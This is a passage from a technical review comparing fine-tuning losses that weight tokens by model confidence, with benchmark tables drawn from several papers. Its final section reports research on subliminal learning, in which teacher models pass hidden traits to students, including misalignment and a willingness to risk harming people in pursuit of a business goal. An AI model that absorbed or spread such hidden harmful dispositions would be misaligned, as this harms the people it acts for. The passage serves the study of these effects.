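| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | not tested | 45.89 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | not tested | 0.00 |

The maths and medical scores are average accuracies over several benchmarks, and the puzzle score is the percentage of exactly correct answers. Compared with the standard loss, using the weight p_y nearly doubled the maths score on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and made little difference to the medical score. The puzzle model learned nothing when trained with this weight.

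The fourth column shows a hard threshold, with a weight of 1 when p_y is at least 0.2 and 0 otherwise. "Sorry", at 0.10, would have no effect on training. On all four maths models, the threshold scored within two points of the weight p_y, and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored higher. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring unlikely labels, and the exact shape of the weight above 0.2 seems to matter much less. Raising α to 10 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also changed the score little, to 31.50.

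Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on subsets of the tokens in the maths data, ranked by the base model's p_y. The least likely 10% of tokens accounted for most of the damage from the standard loss. Training on only the most likely 10% worked best with each of three losses.

That result is strange if the aim is to teach mathematics. With a mean p_y of 0.80, the top tenth must be labels the model already predicts almost with certainty, so they can't contain many new ideas. More likely, training on them makes the model more consistently write what it would mostly have written anyway. This helps on the maths tests, which draw each token at random from p, because a long solution has many chances to include a bad one. A model can score higher by giving bad tokens less probability, even if its top choice never changes. Wu and colleagues tested DFT on mathematics in the same way. In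 Li and colleagues' medical and puzzle tests, the model always wrote its most likely token, so sharper predictions alone would not help.

On the puzzles, fine-tuning with the weight p_y made Qwen2.5-7B worse, which slow learning alone wouldn't explain. Its similarity score, which gives credit for nearly correct answers, fell from 44.92 to 10.15, whereas the standard loss raised it to 82.48. The drop is probably due to the contrast in weight between tokens, because the few labels that start with a decent probability dominate the update. Uniformly small weights can't be the whole reason, since AdamW largely cancels a factor that all tokens share. The standard loss works less generally than the table suggests, though, as the other three models solved only 0.60% to 1.34% of the puzzles with it.

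Further experiments fit the same pattern. The weight p_y worked better for coding, while the standard loss worked better for instruction-following in low-resource languages. In general instruction-following, the advantage shifted from the standard loss toward the weight p_y as Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues varied α, maths accuracy improved until α reached about 1 and then levelled off. Puzzle performance was best at α = 0.1, the lowest value they tried in that sweep, and collapsed as α approached 1.

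They also prove, under several assumptions, that at the first instant of training the standard loss raises the probability of the true next token faster for a poorly prepared model, while the weight p_y raises it faster for a well-prepared one. They assume that the poorly prepared model gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability, and that for the well-prepared model the probabilities of the true token and the label add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, with enough cases below 0.95 to leave room for improvement. They also assume that each position has a single true token and that training can move all the logits equally freely.

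Li and colleagues' proof also requires that enough labels be wrong; otherwise the weight p_y cannot outperform the standard loss. If the label is the true token, a larger weight raises its probability faster, so the standard loss does better at the first instant of training, however good the model is. The theorem therefore supports low trust for a strong model with bad labels, but has little bearing on a strong model with good ones.

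The maths data may not fit that description. Wu and colleagues found that the labels with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". These are usually one of several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and rarely mistakes.

### When the unlikely label is the lesson

Wu and colleagues report that their method, DFT, did worse than the standard loss on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia. The model scored 31.24% before fine-tuning, 36.62% after fine-tuning with the standard loss, and 30.14% after fine-tuning with DFT. When the model doesn't know a fact, it gives its label a low probability, so DFT gives that label a small weight and strengthens answers that were already likely. Wu and colleagues recommend the standard loss for teaching facts, and warn that DFT may also work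 poorly on hard examples.

The same thing can happen in mathematics. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 19,000 correct answers from the much larger Qwen3-235B. The three models had already been instruction-tuned, unlike the base models in Li and colleagues' experiments.

| Average maths score | Before fine-tuning | Standard loss | DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
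| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 |

DFT did worse than the standard loss on all three models, and it left Qwen3-4B-Instruct worse than before fine-tuning. Three models are limited evidence, but a plausible reason is that in data like this, where a stronger model writes the answers and someone checks them, the tokens to which the smaller model assigns low probability are often the ones it needs to learn.

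Reruns of Li and colleagues' comparison show that the result depends heavily on the data and the training set-up. On the same NuminaMath solutions, Xie and colleagues also found that the weight p_y did much better than the standard loss for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scoring 37.33 against 23.88. When they trained that model on OpenR1, another set of maths solutions, the standard loss did better, scoring 40.55 against 32.20. Two smaller models still did better with the weight p_y on OpenR1, so neither the subject nor the dataset alone determines which loss works better.

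The near-tie in medicine doesn't hold up well either. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, Xie and colleagues got 47.41 with the standard loss and 38.60 with the weight p_y. Their learning rate was 2.5 times the one Li and colleagues used for this model, which may explain part of the gap. For Qwen2.5-7B, the weight p_y scored seven points higher than the standard loss, but both losses left the model worse than before fine-tuning.

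Wang and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*. Training with the weight p_y again left the model unable to solve any of the puzzles, but with the standard loss, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 0.78%, compared with 35.20% in the original experiment. The repeat therefore supports the finding that the weight p_y fails on these puzzles, but casts doubt on how reliably the standard loss succeeds.

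These results are mixed because p_y alone can't distinguish bad labels from missing knowledge. If an unfamiliar surname in Natural Questions and a misprint in a maths solution both have a probability of 0.05, DFT can't learn the surname without also learning the misprint. Li and colleagues suggest measuring p_y on examples from each task before choosing its loss. They acknowledge that predicted probability is an imperfect measure of capability, especially when a model is confidently wrong. Choosing one loss per task also doesn't separate good labels from bad ones within a dataset.

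Mixed datasets make this a practical problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of reasoning and general examples. Compared with the standard loss, weighting the loss by p_y raised the average maths score from 9.73 to 13.09 but lowered the general score from 34.79 to 33.37.

### Using the rest of the distribution

How the model spreads its probability over the other tokens gives extra information. A label with probability 0.05 may be one of twenty equally likely tokens, or it may compete with a single token at 0.95. Diao and colleagues call the second case a "confident conflict", and give the example of a label that calls something a "truncated icosahedron" when the model strongly favours "ball".

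Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) sets the token weight to the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by the maximum possible entropy for 20 tokens, about 3.0. The weight doesn't depend on the label. In the running example, the entropy is 1.03, so the weight is 0.34.

Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), from Wang and colleagues, keeps the weight p_y^α but sets α at each position to the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. That sum is close to 0 when the probabilities are spread thinly, which makes DEFT close to the standard loss, and close to 1 when one token dominates, which makes it close to DFT. In the running example, α is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.435, and "Sorry" gets a weight of 0.10^0.435, or 0.37.

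The next table compares the rules in four situations. In the two confident cases, one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each.

| Token weight | Running example, p_y = 0.10 | Even spread over 20 tokens, p_y = 0.05 | Confident, against the label, p_y = 0.01 | Confident, in favour of the label, p_y = 0.97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold at 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
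| DFT | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| EAFT | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DEFT | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

EAFT and DEFT both let the model learn from an unlikely label when its predictions are spread out, whereas DFT and the threshold largely prevent this. When the model confidently predicts a different token, EAFT and DEFT nearly ignore the label. This protects the model from a misprint, but it also preserves the model's own mistakes, because a low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the wrong capital city, the correct label gets almost no weight, even though correction matters a great deal here.

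Diao and colleagues focus mainly on forgetting, the loss of general abilities during specialised fine-tuning. In a pilot experiment, they ignored tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, and forgetting almost disappeared. They conclude that these confident conflicts are the main cause of forgetting. But ignoring those tokens also weakened learning on the target task, so forgetting may have fallen partly because the model learned less.

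EAFT reduces that trade-off. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average score on general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with EAFT, 3.0 with DFT and 4.6 with the standard loss, while the maths score was 69.3 with EAFT and 69.4 with the standard loss. The other two models' general scores also fell least with EAFT, and their maths scores were within about a point of those with the standard loss.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that confident conflicts produce. At the logits, though, the difference is modest. The standard loss's gradient across all the logits has a length of 1.39 in the table's confident conflict and 0.97 in the even spread. If conflicts do harm far out of proportion to this difference, the extra harm must come from how the update passes through the model's shared parameters.

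On base models, EAFT doesn't reproduce DFT's gains in mathematics. Wang and colleagues report 15.76 for EAFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, against 16.80 for the standard loss, 30.35 for DEFT and 32.14 for the weight p_y. They suggest the reason is that confident conflicts are rare in this data. Another possible explanation is that EAFT almost ignores labels the model already predicts confidently (last column of the table), which were the most useful labels in Li and colleagues' experiment with slices of the data.

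DEFT did much better than the weight p_y on the puzzles. With Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 42.97% of them and EAFT solved 47.66%, but neither got above 4% with any of the other three models. One research group measured a score of 35.20 for the standard loss on this task and another measured 0.78, so a single high score is weak evidence for either method. The change in DEFT's α during training is more informative. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, α rose from 0.65 to about 0.95 in mathematics, which is nearly DFT, and from 0.04 to 0.45 on the puzzles, where training began close to the standard loss.

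Wang and colleagues also propose a "Cayley" rule that computes α from p_y alone:

α = (1 − √(1 − p_y)) / (1 + √(1 − p_y))

Under this rule, the weight p_y^α is 0.99 at p_y = 0.01, 0.94 at 0.10, 0.89 at 0.50 and 0.95 at 0.90, and it never drops below about 0.88. The implied target is therefore close to one-hot everywhere, and the loss should behave much like standard SFT. Yet the reported maths score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is 26.01, against 16.80 for the standard loss. Such a small change in weights is unlikely to account for a nine-point gain, so the cause may be a difference between the formula and the code, or something else in the training.

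### Whose confidence, and over how much text

DFT weights each label by p_y from the model being trained, which creates a feedback loop. As a label becomes more likely, its weight grows and its probability rises faster, while a label that becomes less likely loses weight. *PriFT* (2026) found that models drifted further from their pretrained predictions with DFT than with standard SFT. DFT moved likely labels closer to certainty and left unlikely ones more suppressed. The paper recommends computing the weights with a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This stops the feedback, but an unfamiliar fact keeps its low weight throughout training, even after the model has begun to learn it.

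*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually gives all the probability to the most common label, which is a problem when several answers are right. It proposes weights that draw on a separate "privileged prior" and keep some probability on the alternatives.

This kind of feedback matters even more when a model trains repeatedly on its own successful answers. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) studies this setting and contrasts DFT with ForTIFAI, which tries to limit the damage from such training by weakening updates on high-confidence labels, the opposite of what DFT does.

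Training can also weight a whole answer by the model's confidence in it. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, multiply DFT's token weights by a weight for the answer. They average −log p_y over the answer and compare it with the average for the training batch. An answer at or below the batch average keeps a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at one standard deviation above the average and 0.14 at two. "Sorry" would have a total weight of 0.037 in an answer one standard deviation above the average.

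After a warm-up period, the method also replaces some of the persistently unlikely answers with ones the model writes itself. This makes the data easier to fit, but it can replace a correct but difficult answer with an easy but wrong one. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, delayed rewriting raised the reported average from 32.25 to 33.42, while rewriting from the start lowered it to 30.72. The average for DFT was 31.58.

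The maths scores for the untrained models, standard SFT and DFT match those of Wu and colleagues to two decimal places, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues copied them rather than rerunning the comparison. The five benchmark scores behind their reported average of 33.42 average 36.68. The gain may be real, but their paper doesn't establish its size.

A lower weight can't fix every mismatch between a model and its data. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) trained small models on four versions of the same maths problems and found that data with high reward scores could impair their reasoning. The harm appeared with both standard SFT and DFT, which suggests that the answers themselves were the main cause. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, a weight near zero leaves its own predictions as the target, so it learns nothing new from the example.

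## Where the remaining probability goes

A loss that only puts a weight on the label returns the rest of the target to the model's own predictions. Other losses give it to a uniform distribution, a frozen reference model or a teacher. Take the earlier example of a user asking about an inbox that the assistant can't see. The label is "Sorry" and "Please" would be just as good, but "Here" would probably introduce messages that the assistant has made up. Suppose a well-trained teacher gives "Sorry" and "Please" a probability of 0.45 each, and "Here" and "You" 0.05 each. With a label trust of 0.5, the targets are:

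| Residual distribution | Here | You | Sorry | Please |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Uniform | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Frozen reference model | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Teacher | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.725 | 0.225 |

The current model and the reference model give the same probabilities because fine-tuning has just begun. The first target changes with the model, and training on this position alone would take it to the one-hot target. The other three targets are fixed, so the same training would end at them.

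### The model's own predictions, or an even spread

Using the current model as the residual adds no gradient, so "Here" remains twelve times as likely as "Please" in the target, even though "Here" is the bad answer.

This residual also can't correct accidental changes. If updates at other positions raise "You" from 0.25 to 0.50 here, the residual rises with it, and the loss does not push "You" back toward 0.25.

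Label smoothing spreads the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. With V tokens, its loss is

−(1 − λ) log p_y − (λ / V) Σ_k log p_k

Label smoothing sets the label trust to 1 − λ and gives each token 1/V of the residual. At λ = 0.1, the target in the running example is 0.925 for "Sorry" and 0.025 for each of the other tokens. Because the target for the label is below 1, training stops widening the gap between the label's logit and the rest. Xie and colleagues describe label smoothing as a way to reduce overconfidence.

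The uniform distribution describes the alternatives poorly, though. With a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens and λ = 0.1, it gives "Please" a probability of less than one in a million, the same as any fragment of a foreign word. A model that matched this target exactly would pick a token at random about once every ten positions, or about twenty times in a 200-token answer. Training rarely gets that close to the target, and software that discards unlikely tokens during generation would hide much of the damage. But label smoothing raises the probability of "Please" only as it does for every other very unlikely token.

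### A frozen reference model

SFT with a KL penalty, −log p_y + λ KL(reference‖p), uses the model from before fine-tuning (the reference) as its residual, with a label trust of 1/(1 + λ). If the probability of "You" drifts from 0.25 to 0.50, the penalty adds 0.25λ to the gradient on its logit, which pushes the probability back down. The target also includes the reference model's mistakes. At λ = 1, the target probability of "Here" stays at 0.30 throughout training because the reference model gave it a high probability.

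In some experiments, the KL penalty has done surprisingly little to protect a model's other abilities. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on long maths solutions, with and without a penalty of λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a label trust of two-thirds. On average across seven general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.38 with the penalty and 57.90 without it, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.31 with it and 50.49 without it. The maths averages were also slightly lower with the penalty.

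Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add the same penalty to DFT instead. They argue that DFT needs an anchor, and their argument starts from reinforcement learning with a reward for reproducing the recorded answer. The expected reward is hard to maximize directly, but it has a lower bound of the form

expected reward ≥ constant × average over recorded answers of [ q(a) / ref(a) × log P(a) ]

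Here P(a) is the model's probability for the whole answer a, ref is the distribution the recorded answers came from, and q is any suitable distribution over those answers. Maximizing the bound is standard SFT if q equals ref, and a whole-answer version of DFT if q is proportional to ref(a) × P(a). Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's whenever P(a) varies between answers.

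The same choice of q causes the drift, through DFT's feedback loop over whole answers. Training concentrates on fewer and fewer examples, and nothing keeps the model close to its starting point. As P(a) becomes more uneven, the bound loosens again. On medical questions, Zhu and colleagues measured a large and growing KL divergence from the base model under DFT, while their anchored version, ASFT, stayed close to the base model.

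The measurement is better evidence than the proof. The proof covers weights for whole answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned almost nothing when Wu and colleagues trained it with such weights. The proof also doesn't establish when drift outweighs the benefit of the tighter bound.

The anchor is weak, with λ = 0.05, but DFT's gradient is even weaker at many positions. If the label has a probability of 0.001, DFT's gradient on its logit is about 0.001. An accidental rise of 0.25 in some other token makes the anchor produce a restoring gradient of 0.0125, over ten times as large. DFT's gradient dominates at positions where the label is already likely. So the anchor should matter most where DFT has little effect, which is also where drift would otherwise go unchecked.

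Zhu and colleagues tested ASFT on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B, an old model they chose partly to avoid one that had already seen similar data.

| Average score | Before fine-tuning | Standard loss | Standard loss + KL | DFT | ASFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, 10,000 examples | 31.38 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medicine, 30,000 | 31.38 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
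| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.38 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |
| Maths, 10,000 | 12.61 | 16.73 | 16.79 | 27.77 | 28.75 |
| Maths, 30,000 | 12.61 | 19.93 | 18.60 | 27.66 | 27.18 |
| Maths, 100,000 | 12.61 | 19.15 | 19.22 | 26.04 | 30.50 |

In the first row, the KL penalty and the weight p_y each left the model slightly worse than before fine-tuning when used alone, but together they improved it by more than ten points. The two implied targets don't predict such a large interaction.

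The trend with more data doesn't fit the drift explanation very well either. More examples mean more updates and more opportunity to drift, but DFT's medical score rose from 29.19 to 38.06 and ASFT's lead shrank from 12.8 points to 1.9. The baseline is also uncertain, because a second comparison in the paper gives DFT 25.97 for what appears to be the same 10,000-example experiment. In mathematics, ASFT leads slightly at 10,000 examples, trails slightly at 30,000, and leads by 4.5 points at 100,000. However, the five benchmark scores behind DFT's reported average of 26.04 at 100,000 examples average 26.84.

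When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on code, DFT scored 19.8, below the model's score of 20.3 before fine-tuning. ASFT scored 27.0 and plain SFT scored 26.4. ASFT's anchor clearly fixes a problem that DFT has on tasks the model is poorly prepared for. Whether ASFT is much better than plain SFT depends more on the task.

Part of the repair may come from keeping the label's weight from getting too small. Zhu and colleagues also tried adding α times the standard loss to DFT, which makes the token weight p_y + α and needs no reference model. On medical questions this scored between 34 and 37, higher than either DFT or the standard loss alone but well below ASFT. In mathematics the score fell from 27.5 at α = 0.01 to 16.8 at α = 10, as expected, because at α = 10 the loss is practically the standard one.

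Keeping a frozen reference model also takes memory. Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B used 39 gigabytes with the standard loss and 88 with ASFT, which also took 24% longer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, avoids most of the extra memory use because switching off the add-on gives the reference model. ASFT with LoRA needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.45 on the medical questions, compared with 42.03 for full fine-tuning with ASFT.

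### Why clipping is not quite a residual

Proximal SFT also limits how far a model moves, and Xie and colleagues list it with an older copy of the model as its residual. They call the connection schematic. The loss compares the label's current probability with its probability under the older copy:

r = p_y / old_y,  loss = −min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

where clip limits r to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. As long as r is at most 1 + ε, the gradient is that of the standard loss with weight r. Above that, it is zero.

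In the running example, with ε = 0.28, the first target is one-hot because r = 1. When the probability of "Sorry" reaches 0.12, r is 1.2 and the target is (−0.12, −0.05, 1.18, −0.01), a signed target that pushes harder than standard SFT. Once the probability passes 0.128, the gradient vanishes and the target equals the model's current prediction. The older copy's distribution never appears in the target. The older copy contributes only old_y, which determines when the pushing stops, and it never pulls the model back.

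The training software also replaces the older copy with the current model every few steps, so the probability of "Sorry" can rise by another 28% after each replacement and could approach 1 after about ten. Clipping therefore mainly limits how fast the model learns. When *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* kept the older copy fixed, which would make it a true reference model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 13.02 on the AIME 2024 maths competition, up from 11.25 before training. Replacing the copy every four steps gave a score of 22.50, about the same as standard SFT.

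Clipping worked well as a limit on how quickly the model changes. Proximal SFT averaged 61.26 on the general benchmarks for Qwen and 59.25 for Llama, compared with 57.90 and 50.49 for standard SFT, though its maths scores were about a point lower. Much of the difference came from instruction-following, where standard SFT reduced Qwen's score from 73.94 to 54.42 and Proximal SFT reduced it only to 73.03. The clipped tokens were mostly words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long reasoning. A variant that began with standard SFT had the best maths scores, but it reduced Qwen's instruction-following score to 55.07.

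### A teacher's predictions

The residuals so far contain no information about the inbox question that the model lacked before fine-tuning. A teacher can supply some. Distillation trains a model to match the teacher's distribution T, often mixed with the label:

Q = (1 − c) × one-hot + c × T

At c = 0.8, the target in the inbox example is (0.04, 0.04, 0.56, 0.36), which teaches the model that "Please" is a good answer and "Here" isn't. If the teacher has the facts wrong, four-fifths of its error enters the target. Because c is constant, this happens even at positions where the label is clearly better.

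The mixture can be hard to tune. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the NuminaMath solutions, with the model's instruction-tuned version as the teacher. The average maths score was 18.33 at c = 0.2, 24.92 at 0.5, 30.83 at 0.8 and 22.81 at 1.0. Raising c from 0.8 to 1.0, which removed the last fifth of the trust in the label, lowered the score by about eight points.

### Target-SFT

Xie and colleagues' own method, Target-SFT, adjusts that balance at every position. It sets the label trust to p_y, as DFT does, and gives the rest to a residual that combines the model and the teacher:

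Q = p_y × one-hot + (1 − p_y) × r,  with r_k proportional to p_k^(1−η) × T_k^η

The number η, between 0 and 1, controls the teacher's influence on the residual. At η = 0, the residual is the model's own distribution and the method is DFT. At η = 1, the residual is the teacher's distribution.

The residual comes from a small optimization problem. Among all distributions q, find the one with the largest value of

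average of reward(k) over tokens drawn from q − τ × KL(q‖p)

The first term favours tokens with high reward, and the second penalizes distance from the current model. Setting the derivative with respect to each q_k to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives q_k proportional to p_k × exp(reward(k)/τ). If the reward is λ log T_k, q_k is proportional to p_k × T_k^(λ/τ).

The model's exponent is 1 in this solution but 1 − η in the method. Xie and colleagues call the two forms closely related and choose the second because η is easier to interpret. The same optimization also gives the second form exactly, as p_k^(1−η) × T_k^η, when τ = 1 and the reward is η log(T_k/p_k). This rewards tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the model does.

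The inbox example gives these targets:

| η | Here | You | Sorry | Please |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (DFT) | 0.540 | 0.225 | 0.190 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.215 | 0.260 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.155 | 0.395 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.505 | 0.405 |

A teacher can also separate an unfamiliar surname from a misprint when the model being trained gives both a probability of 0.05, whereas DFT has to treat them alike. Suppose one other token has the remaining 0.95. If the teacher gives the surname 0.95 and the misprint 0.01, Target-SFT with η = 0.5 sets a target of 0.525 for the surname and 0.071 for the misprint, while DFT sets 0.098 for both. But if the surname was missing from the teacher's training data too, Target-SFT treats it much like the misprint.

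The label's target probability is p_y + (1 − p_y) × r_y, which is above p_y as long as the residual gives the label any probability. On a single position with one recorded label, Target-SFT therefore still ends at the one-hot target, and the teacher affects only the path training takes to get there. Xie and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, so that path strongly affected their results.

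The experiments compared Target-SFT with the standard loss, the weight p_y and distillation in ten combinations of dataset and model. Six combine two sets of maths solutions with three models, and four use medical data. The teacher was usually the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, and the software kept only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. Each score averages 16 sampled answers per question.

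| Dataset and model | Standard loss | Weight p_y | Distillation | Target-SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.72 | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.88 | 37.33 | 25.76 | 39.49 |
| OpenR1, Qwen3-1.7B | 18.31 | 31.23 | 24.99 | 31.41 |
| OpenR1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.55 | 32.20 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |
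| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.36 | 47.42 | 50.18 | 52.72 |

Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten rows, while the runner-up changed from row to row, so the method's consistency is more impressive than its margins. Its lead over the next-best method was typically about two points and was largest in the first row, at 5.1. The two smallest leads, 0.18 and 0.32 points, are ties, because a second training run could easily differ by that much, even though sampling 16 answers reduces the noise from any one answer.

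In the fourth row, where the standard loss beat the weight p_y, both methods with a teacher scored higher still, but the comparison is uneven because the sampling settings differed. For this model and dataset, Xie and colleagues sampled from the distilled and Target-SFT models at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens, as the teacher's developers recommend. They sampled from the models trained without a teacher at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of tokens more random and errors more likely. Of Target-SFT's leads in this row, only the two-point lead over distillation compares models sampled with the same settings.

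Two further experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B varied the design. On NuminaMath, Target-SFT scored 35.16 with η = 0.2, 38.05 with 0.5 and 34.30 with 1.0. All three beat the weight p_y, which scored 32.94. On OpenR1, Xie and colleagues replaced the residual's weight of 1 − p_y with a constant. The scores were 28.48 for a constant of 0.2, 39.10 for 0.5 and 31.82 for 1.0. The full method, which adapts the weight, scored 41.24, about two points more than the best constant. The weight p_y, which uses no teacher, scored 39.00 on OpenR1.

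The choice of η makes the main results harder to interpret. For each experiment, Xie and colleagues picked η from the same three values. On NuminaMath, the best value scored 3.8 points higher than the worst, a gap larger than most of Target-SFT's leads. Distillation mostly used a fixed c of 0.8.

The teacher also adds information, because an instruction-tuned model has had training that its base model hasn't. Some of Target-SFT's advantage over the standard loss and the weight p_y must come from that training. Distillation is a fairer comparison because it uses the same teacher. Target-SFT beat it in all ten cases, by 0.6 to 16 points, which is good evidence that this way of combining teacher and label is better than a constant mixture. It is weaker evidence that the method sorts good labels from bad ones, because Xie and colleagues didn't add known errors to the training data and count how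 many the method ignored. They also didn't test how the method affects a model's safety.

One of their illustrations shows why such a test would be useful. In three NuminaMath solutions, they mark "rescue" tokens, to which the model assigns low probability and the teacher high probability. One solution is to a puzzle in which day 250 of year N and day 300 of year N + 2 are both Mondays. Those days are 780 or 781 days apart, and neither number is a multiple of 7, so the puzzle has no answer. The recorded solution still concludes that the answer is Friday, and 11 of its 460 tokens are rescue tokens. Because the teacher predicts each token from the recorded text before it, the token that best continues the text after a wrong step may well be part of the error, and Target-SFT will then reinforce it.

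### What else a teacher passes on

A teacher can be right about every token and still change the model in ways the developers didn't intend. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs that have no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. Researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest with the standard loss, and ask for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

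The student in that experiment trains on one-hot targets, so the effect doesn't need soft targets, meaning a teacher's full distribution instead of one sampled token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, implanted animal preferences in small models and compared training on soft and one-hot targets. Both passed on the preference, but soft targets did so more consistently and with less training.

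In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference between soft targets and one-hot labels to label noise. If labels are sampled randomly from the teacher, one-hot targets average out to the teacher's distribution, which is the soft target. In their experiment, the trait was a known vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student could learn only a vector of the same kind, so they could measure directly how much of the trait the student learned. On the same number sequences, the student recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples with soft targets, but remained well short with tens of thousands of one-hot examples. The components of the vector that barely affect the numbers are the slowest to learn and the most easily obscured by sampling noise.

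More worrying traits also transfer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful answers in a narrow area, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. Students became misaligned through ordinary SFT on the teacher's text, and more strongly through distillation on the teacher's full distribution. Students also became misaligned when they wrote the text themselves and the teacher only scored it, so removing suspicious text from the data can't be a complete defence.

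The training text can even be correct and useful. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one to risk harming people in pursuit of a business goal and one to avoid such risks. Both versions answered the same science and maths questions, and Tang and Yen fine-tuned smaller models from other families or generations on only the correct answers. When Qwen2.5-7B then had to choose between a goal and people's safety, it avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after training on the cautious version's answers and 31% after training on the other's.

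The two teachers' top predictions differed at about 2% of positions. Excluding those positions from the loss reduced the gap from 28 points to 20 for this student, and from 23 to 10 for Granite-4.1-8B. Excluding the same number of random positions didn't reduce it. A teacher from the Mistral family had a weaker effect. The students' willingness to comply with openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. Soft targets also didn't always have the stronger effect. When the students wrote their own answers and the Qwen3 teachers scored them, the gaps were only 7 and 9 points, although on a different set of questions.

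Students seem most likely to pick up a teacher's traits when the two models are closely related. In the number experiments with one-hot labels by Tang and colleagues, 97% of students that started from the same model as their teacher acquired a stronger preference than any student in the control group. Among students with a different starting point and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. Target-SFT usually uses an instruction-tuned version of the student's own base model as the teacher, so it is closer to the riskier case.

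Keeping only the teacher's top 64 tokens is unlikely to reduce transfer. Tang and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when they kept 5 to 30 tokens, and weaker with the full vocabulary. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced transfer but didn't eliminate it.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared with LoRA, though its strength varied greatly with the size of the add-on, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of replies when the prompt matched the one from training and in 13% when there was no prompt. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. The animal-preference effect is evidently fragile, but full fine-tuning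 doesn't reliably prevent it.

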